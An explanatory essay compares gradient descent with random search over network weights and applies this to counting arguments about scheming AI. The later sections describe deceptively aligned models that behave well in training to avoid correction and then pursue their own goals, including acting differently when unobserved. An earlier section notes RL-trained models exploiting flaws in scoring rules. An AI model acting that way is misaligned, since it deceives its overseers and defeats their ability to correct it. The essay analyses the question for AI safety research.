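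Random search, as defined for classifiers, keeps drawing weights until a network makes no training errors, but a language model normally never reaches that point. If a sentence continues with "tea" half the time and "coffee" the other half, the best possible prediction gives each word a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. A model could only get a lower loss by memorising the individual sentences.

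Developers also often show the model each text only once or a few times. Nearly every batch is then new, so the training loss measures how well the model predicts unfamiliar text. This makes it less puzzling that the model doesn't just memorise its data. But many functions can have about the same loss and behave differently on text unlike the training data, so it still matters which one training finds.

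Later stages of training start from the pretrained weights, which are far from random, so the distribution that initialises a new network is the wrong prior for those stages.

### Low loss in place of zero error

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, state a version of the account that allows for errors. In this version, the probability density of ending at weights $\theta$ is

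$$p(\theta\mid S)\propto \rho(\theta)\,e^{-L(\theta)},$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the initial weights and $L$ is the total loss over the training data. This is still Bayes' rule, but the likelihood can now take any value between 0 and 1.

Under this rule, a function that fits better can be more likely than one with a larger volume. Suppose random weights are 10^1,000,000 times as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one, but the complex function's loss is lower by 0.01 per token. The two are equally likely after about 230 million tokens, and the complex function is more likely after that. If the losses differ by only 0.000001 per token, the simple function remains more likely for about 2.3 trillion tokens. The architecture can therefore still determine which function is more likely when both predict the training text almost equally well.

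Scherlis and Belrose think this version is probably false for real networks, and a simple case shows one reason. Suppose the loss is $x^2/2$ along one direction and $10x^2/2$ along another, and both starting values have a standard deviation of 1. After one unit of time, idealised gradient descent reduces the standard deviations to 0.37 and 0.00005, whereas the formula above gives 0.71 and 0.30. So gradient descent spreads its solutions within a single valley quite differently from random search.

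The researchers therefore also give a weaker version, which only compares whole regions of weights. For two regions $A$ and $B$ with low training loss,

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\ln\frac{\mu_0(A)}{\mu_0(B)}+\ln\frac{\text{average of } f_t \text{ over } A}{\text{average of } f_t \text{ over } B}.$$

Here $\mu_0(A)$ is the probability that the initial weights fall in $A$, and $f_t$ is the factor by which $t$ steps of training have changed the probability density at a given point. The first term is the random-search prediction and the second is the optimiser's correction. The hypothesis is that the first term is still larger at the end of training.

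For later stages of training, one can replace the initial distribution with a bell curve centred on the pretrained weights. The random-search account would then predict that further training finds each solution about as often as random sampling from this bell curve does, counting only the sampled networks that do the new task equally well.

### What untrained language models prefer

The account also depends on random weights favouring useful functions in the transformers used for language. Teney and colleagues found that GPT-2 with random weights produces fairly repetitive text. Micah Goldblum and colleagues had reported a similar result in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023).

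They had each randomly initialised GPT-2 generate one sequence of ten tokens, using only two possible tokens. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. Only two of the 1,024 possible sequences have complexity 1, so coin flips would produce one of them 0.2% of the time. The random networks produced simple sequences far more often than complex ones, with probabilities that fell exponentially as complexity rose. The networks could also predict the next token of a simple sequence better than chance.

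Sequences of 100 tokens gave a similar result. The researchers generated 100,000 sequences each from random networks, from pretrained networks and uniformly at random. Both kinds of network produced simpler sequences on average than uniform sampling did.

Pretrained GPT-2 had an even stronger preference for simple sequences. But the training text is highly structured, and random search conditioned on the same text might strengthen the preference just as much, so this result doesn't show a bias of gradient descent.

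The experiments show that random transformers have a simplicity bias, but the repetitive output is only weak evidence that this bias favours good language models. A network that ignores the preceding text and always favours the same token produces very simple sequences, but it is useless as a language model.

### The chance of drawing a trained language model

Scherlis and Belrose estimated how likely random weights are to land in the region around one trained network. They counted a network as part of the region if the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between its predictions and those of the trained network was below 0.01. This divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and changing a prediction from 50/50 to 57/43 gives a value of about 0.01. Every network on the straight line between the two also had to stay within the limit.

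As in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, the method moves the weights in random directions and records how far they can go. Some directions have no limit. For example, in a digit classifier, a weight attached to a pixel that is always blank can take any value. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weighted each point by its probability under the initial distribution, which keeps the total finite.

Simple sampling badly underestimates the volume of a region that is much longer in some directions than in others. Suppose a region in 1,000 dimensions is an ellipsoid that extends a distance of 1 along half of its axes and 100 along the other half. Its volume is 100^500, or 10^1000, times that of a ball with radius 1. But a random direction has a component along every axis, and the short axes limit the distance to the boundary to about 1.4. Each sample estimates the relative volume by raising this distance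 to the power of 1,000, which gives only about 10^150, so a typical estimate is too low by a factor of about 10^850. The average over all directions is correct because a tiny fraction of them run almost exactly along the long axes and contribute nearly all of the volume, but no realistic number of samples would include one of these directions.

To reduce the error, the researchers sampled more often along directions that affect the network less, then corrected for the uneven sampling. They found these directions from the squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already records. The larger of two estimates is almost always closer to the true volume. This is because the estimates are never negative and are right on average, so the chance that one is too high by a factor of 10^100 is at most 10^-100. This sampling method raised the estimates considerably, but nobody knows how far below the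 true volume they remain.

The researchers measured three networks: a digit classifier with 4,810 weights, an image network with 3.4 million weights trained on CIFAR-10, and Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million. For Pythia, they compared predictions on 20 passages of text with about 11,000 tokens in total. They estimated the probability of drawing its region at random as

$$\frac{1}{10^{360{,}000{,}000}}.$$

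That is about as unlikely as if every weight separately had to hit a target with odds of one in 400 billion.

This number is the probability of landing in one solution's region, whereas random search's chance of success depends on the total probability of all solutions that predict equally well. Some of those solutions are copies of the same network with its units in a different order. A single layer of 512 interchangeable units has about 10^1166 orderings, which hardly changes an exponent of 360 million. But there may also be a vast number of solutions that aren't copies, and the method doesn't count them. The estimate rules out finding this particular model by drawing weights at random, but we can't tell from it whether gradient descent favours the solutions with the most volume.

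To compare good and bad solutions, Scherlis and Belrose trained a second copy of the image network with an extra loss term that rewarded mistakes on a separate "poison" set. This copy still had a low training loss but predicted worse on new images. Its region was larger than the normal network's for much of training but smaller by the end. The change came at around step 30,000, when the copy's performance on the poison set and on ordinary new images also began to diverge strongly.

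The volume hypothesis would lead us to expect this of a network that overfits its data, but the researchers made the comparison for only one image architecture and did not repeat it with a language model. A later post on the blog of EleutherAI, the research group where Scherlis and Belrose worked, also casts doubt on how much we can learn from local volume. In random networks, larger weights and extra layers did not lead to smaller volumes, although *Neural Redshift* had linked them to more complex functions in some architectures. On modular addition, networks with ReLU units and networks with a smoother unit called GELU had similar volumes, but more of the GELU networks learned to predict well.

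### Random changes to a pretrained model

Random search works much better when it starts from a pretrained model. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made thousands of copies of a language model and added a small random number to every weight of each copy. They scored the copies on 200 examples of a task, kept the best 50 and combined their answers to new questions by voting. The method, RandOpt, uses no gradients and makes each copy independently of the others.

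On models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, RandOpt mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods that used the same training computation. The comparison somewhat favours RandOpt, because it combined 50 answers by vote while the standard methods usually gave only one. RandOpt was much less effective when it used only the single best copy of the model.

Larger models had more useful changes near their existing weights. In the Qwen2.5 family, 0% of random changes to the model with 0.5 billion weights left its accuracy on school mathematics problems at least as high as before, compared with 64% for the model with 32 billion. On Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number, the share rose from 8% to 60%. Changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt others.

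RandOpt worked only with pretraining. When the researchers applied it to models with random weights, accuracy stayed near zero at every size they tried. They also tested a toy version in which a small network had to continue curves. Random changes to an untrained network produced no useful continuations of a straight line, but they did after the network had trained on many types of curve. After training on straight lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect and random changes did not improve it.

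These results are therefore very weak evidence about random search from scratch. The probability of drawing a good model near the pretrained weights is the probability of landing near those weights, multiplied by the share of good models there. If the first factor is one in 10^360,000,000, as in the estimate for Pythia, and one nearby model in a thousand is good, the product is one in 10^360,000,003. RandOpt avoids almost all of this difficulty because it searches around weights that gradient descent has already found.

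The gains also include some fairly superficial changes. Gan and Isola checked how RandOpt improved a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on school mathematics problems. On 19.0% of the questions, RandOpt corrected only the format of an answer that was already right. On another 12.3%, it corrected a wrong answer.

### Do the gains depend on the weights?

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then obtained most of them without changing any weights. A language model scores each possible next token, then turns the scores into probabilities. They drew a random number for each token in the vocabulary and added the same numbers to the scores at every step. They made 1,000 versions of the model this way, kept the best 50 and combined their answers by voting.

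They also tried a vote among ordinary sampled answers from the unchanged model, without any selection. The random weight changes had an advantage in this comparison because they were selected from 5,000 candidates. The table gives the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights.

| Task | Original model | Random weight changes | Random token scores | Vote without selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
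| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| Olympiad mathematics (OlympiadBench) | 38.0% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 49.8% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 64.3% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 74.4% |

With 5,000 candidates for both methods, the difference between random weights and random token scores was too small to detect in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Of the other six, each method was clearly better in three. In weaker models, choosing the best versions mattered more, since a vote among mostly wrong answers doesn't help.

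Random token scores can't give a model new internal computations, so most of the improvement on these tasks seems to come from varied answers, selection and voting, and doesn't require specialised solutions near the pretrained weights. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out that such solutions exist, and they tested language models only up to 7 billion weights.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) also repeats the search, and its results suggest that how often the search finds experts depends heavily on the task. Across 18 models, an average of 20% of the shortlisted copies counted as experts on school mathematics. For a set of simple behaviours, such as copying text or writing in bullet points, the average was only 1.3%. Within a model, the search found experts for the behaviours that occupied the widest regions. This fits the idea that random search finds whatever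 takes up the most volume nearby, but the results also show that useful changes can be rare even around pretrained weights.

### Evolution strategies still follow a slope

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, also trained language models without computing gradients, but their method is less like random search. At each step, it tries 30 random changes $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_{30}$, scores the resulting models and moves the weights by

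$$\frac{\alpha}{30}\sum_{n=1}^{30} R_n\,\varepsilon_n ,$$

where $R_n$ is the normalised score of change $n$ and $\alpha$ sets the step size. It then repeats this from the new weights.

On Countdown, this raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best reinforcement learning run reached 32.5%. It raised the accuracy of a Llama model with 8 billion weights from 8.1% to 61.2%, compared with 51.3% for reinforcement learning.

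A small change raises or lowers the score roughly in proportion to how far it moves up or down the slope. Changes that point uphill get larger weights in the sum, so on average the sum points uphill too. Evolution strategies are therefore a noisy form of gradient-based search, even though they never calculate a gradient directly. Their success shows that training a pretrained model doesn't require exact gradients, but not that drawing independent models at random would work as well.

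It is still surprising that 30 changes are enough. In a space with 3 billion dimensions, 30 random directions capture only about one ten-thousandth of the length of the gradient, and the rest of each step is noise. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) describes a possible explanation, which is that useful updates to a pretrained model need only a few directions. Noise in the other directions would then do little harm. This could also explain RandOpt's success. If an improvement requires the right sign in ten independent directions, a random change has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing it, compared with about 10^-301 if it requires the right sign in 1,000.

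The choice of method may also affect what the model learns. Qiu and colleagues report that models trained with reinforcement learning tended to exploit flaws in the scoring rule unless a penalty was added, while models trained with evolution strategies behaved reasonably. They attribute this to evolution strategies improving the average score of many nearby models, which is harder to do by exploiting a flaw that only a few of them share. If they are right, the optimiser noticeably affects the outcome of later training, even when the starting weights are the same.

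### Does longer training look less like random search?

A comment under Skalse's forum post suggests that training might look less like random search with more gradient descent. This matters for language models because they train for far more steps than the small classifiers in most of the experiments.

The two-term formula shows how this could happen. Before training, $f_t$ equals 1 everywhere, so the optimiser's correction is zero. Training can then shift probability from one region to another. If every run settles in a region for good, the correction stops growing, because further steps only move the weights within that region and the odds between regions stay the same. The correction can grow further only if something, such as weight decay or the noise from small batches, still carries runs from one region to another.

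The evidence from small networks is mixed. Extra training brought Mingard and colleagues' digit classifiers closer to the random-search prediction, but it moved Peleg and Hein's networks, trained on only 16 images, further from it. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* reported that regions for modular arithmetic kept shrinking even while test accuracy did not change. It did not find a comparable reduction on MNIST, and it says it is unknown whether its results on volume extend to language modelling.

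The region around Pythia also shrank throughout pretraining. Random search would also return smaller regions if it had to reach a lower loss on more text, so the shrinkage doesn't show that training was moving away from random search. Extra steps in pretraining usually bring extra data, and in small networks more data narrowed the gap between training and random search, so any effect of the extra steps is hard to isolate.

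The optimiser could matter more than the number of steps. Developers commonly train language models with Adam or similar methods. Scherlis and Belrose conjecture that these methods may partly undo the architecture's preference for simple functions, because they adjust for how strongly each weight affects the output.

Scherlis and Belrose also propose a more direct test: estimating the volume of starting weights that lead to a given behaviour after training. That volume is almost exactly the optimiser probability, so researchers could compare it with the volume of weights that already show the behaviour. They suggest that the training Jacobian, a table of how much each final weight depends on each starting weight, might make the estimate possible without training a model millions of times.

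## When does a small departure from random search matter?

How far gradient descent departs from random search depends partly on the unit of measurement. The same difference can be tiny as a share of a probability and large as an error rate. A difference can also be undetectable on both scales and still determine which of two networks training produces, if the two behave alike on every input anyone checks.

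### One gap on several scales

Mingard and colleagues found that a labelling's probabilities under SGD and random search were typically within a factor of ten of each other. That is a difference of at most 3.3 bits, where each bit is a factor of two. By comparison, a labelling of 100 test images that turns up in one training run out of 1,000 is about 90 bits more likely than the average labelling, which has probability 2^-100. Random search accounts for nearly all of those 90 bits.

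But almost any optimiser would look minor on this scale. In the experiment by Peleg and Hein with 16 training images, random search got 17.2% of the test images wrong and SGD got 3.7% wrong. Suppose, to keep the sum simple, that every test image is equally hard and that errors on different images are independent. SGD would then label 100 images perfectly about 2.3% of the time, and random search about six times in a billion. That makes SGD 3.6 million times as likely to get a perfect score, a difference of 22 bits. Random search, however, is already 73 bits above the average labelling. So an optimiser that removes nearly four-fifths of the errors gets credit for less than a quarter of the bits. (The real difference is probably smaller, since randomly drawn networks vary a lot in accuracy and the best of them would raise random search's chance of a perfect score.)

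The next table compares error rates by both subtraction and division. Its first row comes from Mingard and colleagues and its second from Peleg and Hein. The other rows use the base network of Pakman and colleagues, trained with full-batch gradient descent. "Uniform choice" is the error of a function picked uniformly from all those that fit the training data. The architecture's factor is the uniform-choice error divided by random search's error, and the optimiser's factor is random search's error divided by gradient descent's.

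| Training images | Uniform choice | Random search | Gradient descent | Optimiser's gain in points | Architecture's factor | Optimiser's factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 digits, two classes | 50% | 1.61% | 1.88% | −0.3 | 31 | 0.9 |
| 16 digits, two classes | 50% | 17.2% | 3.7% | 13.5 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| 30 digits, ten classes | 90% | 71.5% | 41.3% | 30.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 600 digits, ten classes | 90% | 25.0% | 11.5% | 13.5 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
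| 30 clothing photos, ten classes | 90% | 68.3% | 41.2% | 27.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 600 clothing photos, ten classes | 90% | 32.7% | 23.6% | 9.1 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

The optimiser gains 13.5 points with both 16 and 600 digits, but it divides the errors by 4.6 in one case and by 2.2 in the other.

The choice of scale even affects whether gradient descent's advantage grows or shrinks with more data. Between 30 and 600 digits, its lead shrinks from 30.2 percentage points to 13.5, while the ratio of errors grows from 1.7 to 2.2. The lead in points shrank in all 12 of Pakman and colleagues' comparisons. The ratio shrank in all six comparisons on clothing photos but grew in five of the six on digits, although some of these changes are small compared with the variation between training runs. Their conclusion that the advantage generally diminishes with more data is therefore well supported for percentage points,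 but for ratios it depends on the images.

The architecture's own factor grew much faster than the optimiser's, rising from 1.3 to 3.6 with digits. So even where gradient descent's relative advantage over random search increased, the architecture accounted for a larger share of the total improvement over a uniform choice. That share is probably the right measure for explaining why networks predict well at all, but the ratio of errors is more useful for choosing between two trained networks.

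### What a test set lumps together

All these measures depend on a test set. Mingard and colleagues group together networks that give the test images the same labels, and describe this as a coarse-graining of the functions on all possible images. Networks in the same group can differ quite a lot on other images. Two networks that disagree on 1% of ordinary images have a 37% chance of agreeing on all of 100 images picked at random.

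The factor of ten also depends on the size of the test set. If the probabilities of a labelling under SGD and random search differ by a factor of ten on one set of 100 images, and by the same factor in the same direction on the next 100, they differ by a factor of 100 on the two sets together. If this pattern continued, the factor would be 10^100 on 10,000 images. Measured in bits, the difference would still be the same small share of the total, since the average labelling of 10,000 images has a probability of only about 10^-3010. Differences on separate sets may partly cancel, so the real growth could be slower. Mingard and colleagues also found close agreement on other test sets, but those sets were about as small as the original.

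Coarse-graining can also hide a difference completely. Suppose a group contains two functions, A and B, which agree on every training and test image but differ on some rare kind of input. When the two procedures land in this group, random search returns A 90% of the time and SGD returns B 90% of the time. If both land in the group 5% of the time, the experiment shows perfect agreement for that group.

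Whether a given optimiser bias matters in such a case depends on how close the odds of A and B are under random search. If random search is twice as likely to find A as B, and the optimiser's bias multiplies the odds of B by ten, the odds become five to one for B, and the probability of A falls from 67% to 17%. If random search is a million times as likely to find A as B, A is still 100,000 times as likely with the same bias. The 100 bits that separate a good labelling from an average one don't affect these odds, because A and B both have that advantage.

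### Equal scores, different behaviour

Networks that behave alike in training sometimes behave differently elsewhere. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Evan Hubinger, 2022) describes an agent that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a gold coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level. The agent learned to go right, and it ignored the coin when it was somewhere else. An agent that looked for the coin would have scored just as well in training.

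He also describes a classifier trained on blue examples of one shape and red examples of another. When the colours are swapped, the classifier could use either colour or shape, and it consistently uses colour. Shah and colleagues set up the same kind of choice with collages of digits and photographs.

In another of Hubinger's examples, researchers trained several copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, further on exactly the same data. Some of the copies then performed alike on other tasks, and some performed completely differently. He concludes that the path each copy took through training must have mattered.

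The differences between the copies of BERT don't show that the optimiser's path matters, because random search has no path and its results can vary just as much. In the linear model with two weights, for example, training and random search give exactly the same wide spread of outputs for a new input. To show that the optimiser causes the differences between the copies, one would have to compare them with randomly sampled networks that fit the same data. The results for colour and for the coin also lack this comparison, since both concern only trained networks. Perhaps most random networks that fit those examples also go by colour.

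A few more training examples can matter much more than the optimiser's biases. According to a commenter under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024), the CoinRun researchers stopped the agent from always going right by moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes. Random search would respond to such episodes too, because it rejects any network that fails one, however much of parameter space is taken up by networks that always go right.

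### Counting models with unwanted goals

The choice between solutions that look the same in training matters for AI safety. Some researchers worry about deceptive alignment, also called scheming. A scheming system has a goal that its developers did not intend. It behaves well in training so that training won't change it, and it plans to pursue its own goal later. In training it would behave just like a well-intentioned system, so which of the two training produces depends on the inductive bias.

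Hubinger assumes that training is demanding enough that any successful model understands exactly what its developers want. He then compares three kinds of model:

- Internally aligned models have the developers' goal built in.
- Corrigibly aligned models find out what the developers want and do that.
- Deceptively aligned models have some other long-term goal and play along for now.

He doesn't claim to know the inductive bias of training, so he makes the comparison under two assumptions. With high path dependence, different training runs can end at very different models, so one has to work out which changes gradient descent would make and in what order. With low path dependence, similar training processes all end at essentially the same simple solution, regardless of the route. In 2022 he leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

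The random-search account supports Hubinger's argument at this step. As evidence for low path dependence, he cites grokking, in which runs eventually arrive at the same exact algorithm, and the work of Mingard and colleagues. He takes their result to mean that the distribution of the initial weights and the parameter-function map explain most of the inductive bias. If so, one can mostly ignore gradient descent and ask which kind of model takes up the most weight space.

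The evidence is too weak to support this step. Hubinger describes the experiment as a comparison of final sets of weights, but Mingard and colleagues compared groups of networks that made the same predictions on a small test set. Hubinger's three kinds of model behave identically in training and presumably would on ordinary tests too, so they would all fall into one group. Even if SGD and random search reach each group with similar probability, SGD may divide its runs differently within a group. Nor would a perfect match imply that all runs end at the same solution, since random search may return many different ones. Grokking also does not fit this step well, because a run that stops during the delay before the network generalizes can be far from what random search would return.

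Assuming low path dependence, Hubinger then counts the ways a model could turn out aligned or deceptive. There is essentially one way to have exactly the developers' goal. There are more ways to be corrigibly aligned, because a model can identify what the developers want in several equivalent ways. There are a huge number of ways to be deceptive, because almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to behave as the developers want during training.

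He restates this in terms of simplicity. If a model consists of a description of the world, a procedure for making plans and a goal, then all three kinds of model need about the same description and procedure. They differ mainly in how much information it takes to specify the goal. A complicated human goal takes many bits, while a deceptive model can have the simplest possible long-term goal, so its advantage grows as the intended goal gets more complicated.

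A preference for less computation, by contrast, works against deceptive models, because they have to work out each time that they should act as training rewards. Hubinger doubts that this helps much. He points to an experiment in which the smallest models that could just fit the training data made the worst predictions, and he infers that a strong preference for less computation would make models worse at everything.

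He reaches the same conclusion under high path dependence, but by a different argument. Early in training, he expects a model to have rough goals that only partly match the intended one. Correcting these goals takes many small steps, while making them long-term takes one short step, after which the model has a reason to use everything it knows about what its developers want. Gradient descent follows the steepest improvement, so he expects it to take the short step. This argument doesn't rely on random search, so evidence of a strong optimiser bias would not refute it.

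Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* distinguishes two versions of the counting argument. In the strict version, models that don't scheme need fairly specific goals to do well in training, whereas schemers can have a very wide range of goals. There are therefore "more" schemers, and other things being equal we should expect SGD to select one. The hazy version is only that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a reason to think training avoids it. Carlsmith finds the hazy version more persuasive, though he calls it "not especially principled". Both versions rest on counting goals, or ways of having them, and not on an experiment about random weights.

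### Functions, weights or goals?

Belrose and Pope reject both versions, showing that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Networks that predict well have to compute fairly specific functions, while networks that merely memorise their training data can do anything on new inputs. There are "more" networks that memorise, so by this reasoning training should produce one.

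Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. A function picked uniformly from those that fit the training problems would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting each of the others right, or about 5,000 correct answers in 100 million. Yet real networks do learn to add, and they do so even though bad solutions exist nearby. In an experiment that Belrose and Pope cite, researchers found networks with nearly perfect training accuracy but a test accuracy below 53%, where guessing gives 50%. These networks were close in weight space to those that SGD passed through on its way to a test accuracy of 98.5%.

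The parody counts functions and gives each the same weight, but random search gives some functions more weight than others, as the toy unit showed. The random-search account explains why the parody fails, so the failure isn't evidence against random search.

Hubinger made a similar point in his own defence in the later discussion. He said the arguments he likes have always been about parameterisations, the different settings or programs that produce a behaviour. A simple rule has many parameterisations because a short program leaves many spare bits that can take any value. If we count parameterisations, most of them can belong to the simple rule, and the argument no longer predicts that networks only memorise.

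Suppose there are one intended goal and 1,024 unintended goals, each taking up some volume of weight space. If each unintended goal has 1/1,024 of the intended goal's volume, the unintended goals together are as likely as the intended one. If each has a millionth of its volume, their combined probability is about 0.1%. We can't infer these probabilities from the number of goals without knowing their volumes, and nobody has measured the volume of any goal. Hubinger said he would be happy to count over the actual weights of a network, but we don't understand them well enough to do it. At least one of his critics in the discussion agreed. One of the essay's authors accepted that the distribution of the initial weights is the right measure, but would no longer call the result a counting argument.

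Commenters under the essay later discussed whether counting goals still matters once each goal has a weight. One notes that the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* still relies on there being "many ways to perform well in training". The same could be said of image classifiers and of assistants that follow instructions in languages they were not tuned on, yet those mostly generalise as intended. Another commenter replies that counting and simplicity amount to the same thing, since a goal with fewer fixed bits has more settings. On this view, the argument still holds if unintended goals have the larger total under every reasonable set of weights. That is possible, but it is a claim about volumes. Countless strange policies fit a training set in which the coin occasionally moves, yet the agent learned to collect the coin, which shows that intuition is a poor guide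 to volumes.

The second commenter also says that we should state what we assume. Random networks are terrible at long-term planning and deception, so competent schemers are extremely rare in a simple count of networks. But if we assume a system that can plan well, training has already found that ability, and the remaining question is which goal comes with it.

Belrose and Pope also argue from the architecture that scheming is unlikely. Networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that nobody is watching. Experiments by Teney and colleagues showed this bias in many untrained networks. It is less clear how much of it remains in a trained language model, which has to reverse its answer when a question gains the word "not". Belrose and Pope put the chance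 that scheming emerges spontaneously at about 0.1% or less. Their parody refutes the uniform count, but refuting an argument for scheming isn't evidence that the chance is so low, so their estimate depends on these further arguments about inductive bias.

### A count needs a sampling process

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a post on LessWrong, compares the dispute to Bertrand's paradox, which concerns an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle and a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we choose the chord. It is 1/3 if we choose the two endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The post argues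 that "a random goal" likewise has no definite meaning until someone says how the goal is chosen.

Random search is a well-defined procedure, so the share of schemers among the networks it returns is a definite number once we have a test for scheming. If SGD matches random search closely enough, that number also applies to SGD. This is the best reason to bring random search into the debate, and it is why the closeness of the match matters so much.

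A commenter on the post proposes something similar. Some of the possible weight settings of an enormous language model would make it superintelligent, and the commenter expects a vanishingly small fraction of those to make it friendly too. The post's author replies that the selection process matters more than the share of possibilities that have a given trait. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, yet evolution produces legs all the time.

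The commenter counts every setting that is intelligent enough, but random search would keep only those that also behave as required on all the training examples. The share of friendly systems could be very different in the two groups, so part of what the author attributes to selection could also happen under random search.

### What a strong optimiser bias would change

Hubinger measures the difficulty of avoiding deceptive models in bits. If inductive bias favours deceptive models by 10 bits, they are about 1,000 times as likely as the alternative, and he thinks something as simple as combining several models might make up the difference. If it favours them by 10,000 bits, developers may have to change training fundamentally. He says we don't know which figure is closer to the truth.

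How much an optimiser bias matters depends on this number. A bias of a factor of ten against deceptive models would reduce odds of 1,000 to one in their favour to 100 to one, and would make no practical difference to a gap of 10,000 bits. If the weights favoured deceptive models by only two to one, the same bias would make them less likely than the alternative. The bias could also favour deceptive models. We can't infer its direction or size for goals from the experiments on digits and clothing, because they measured which labels networks give to ordinary images.

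If the optimiser bias were large, counting weight settings would no longer be a good way to predict what training produces, whether or not the count favoured schemers. We would instead have to count the starting points from which training leads to a schemer. Scherlis and Belrose propose estimating such counts for behaviours in general.
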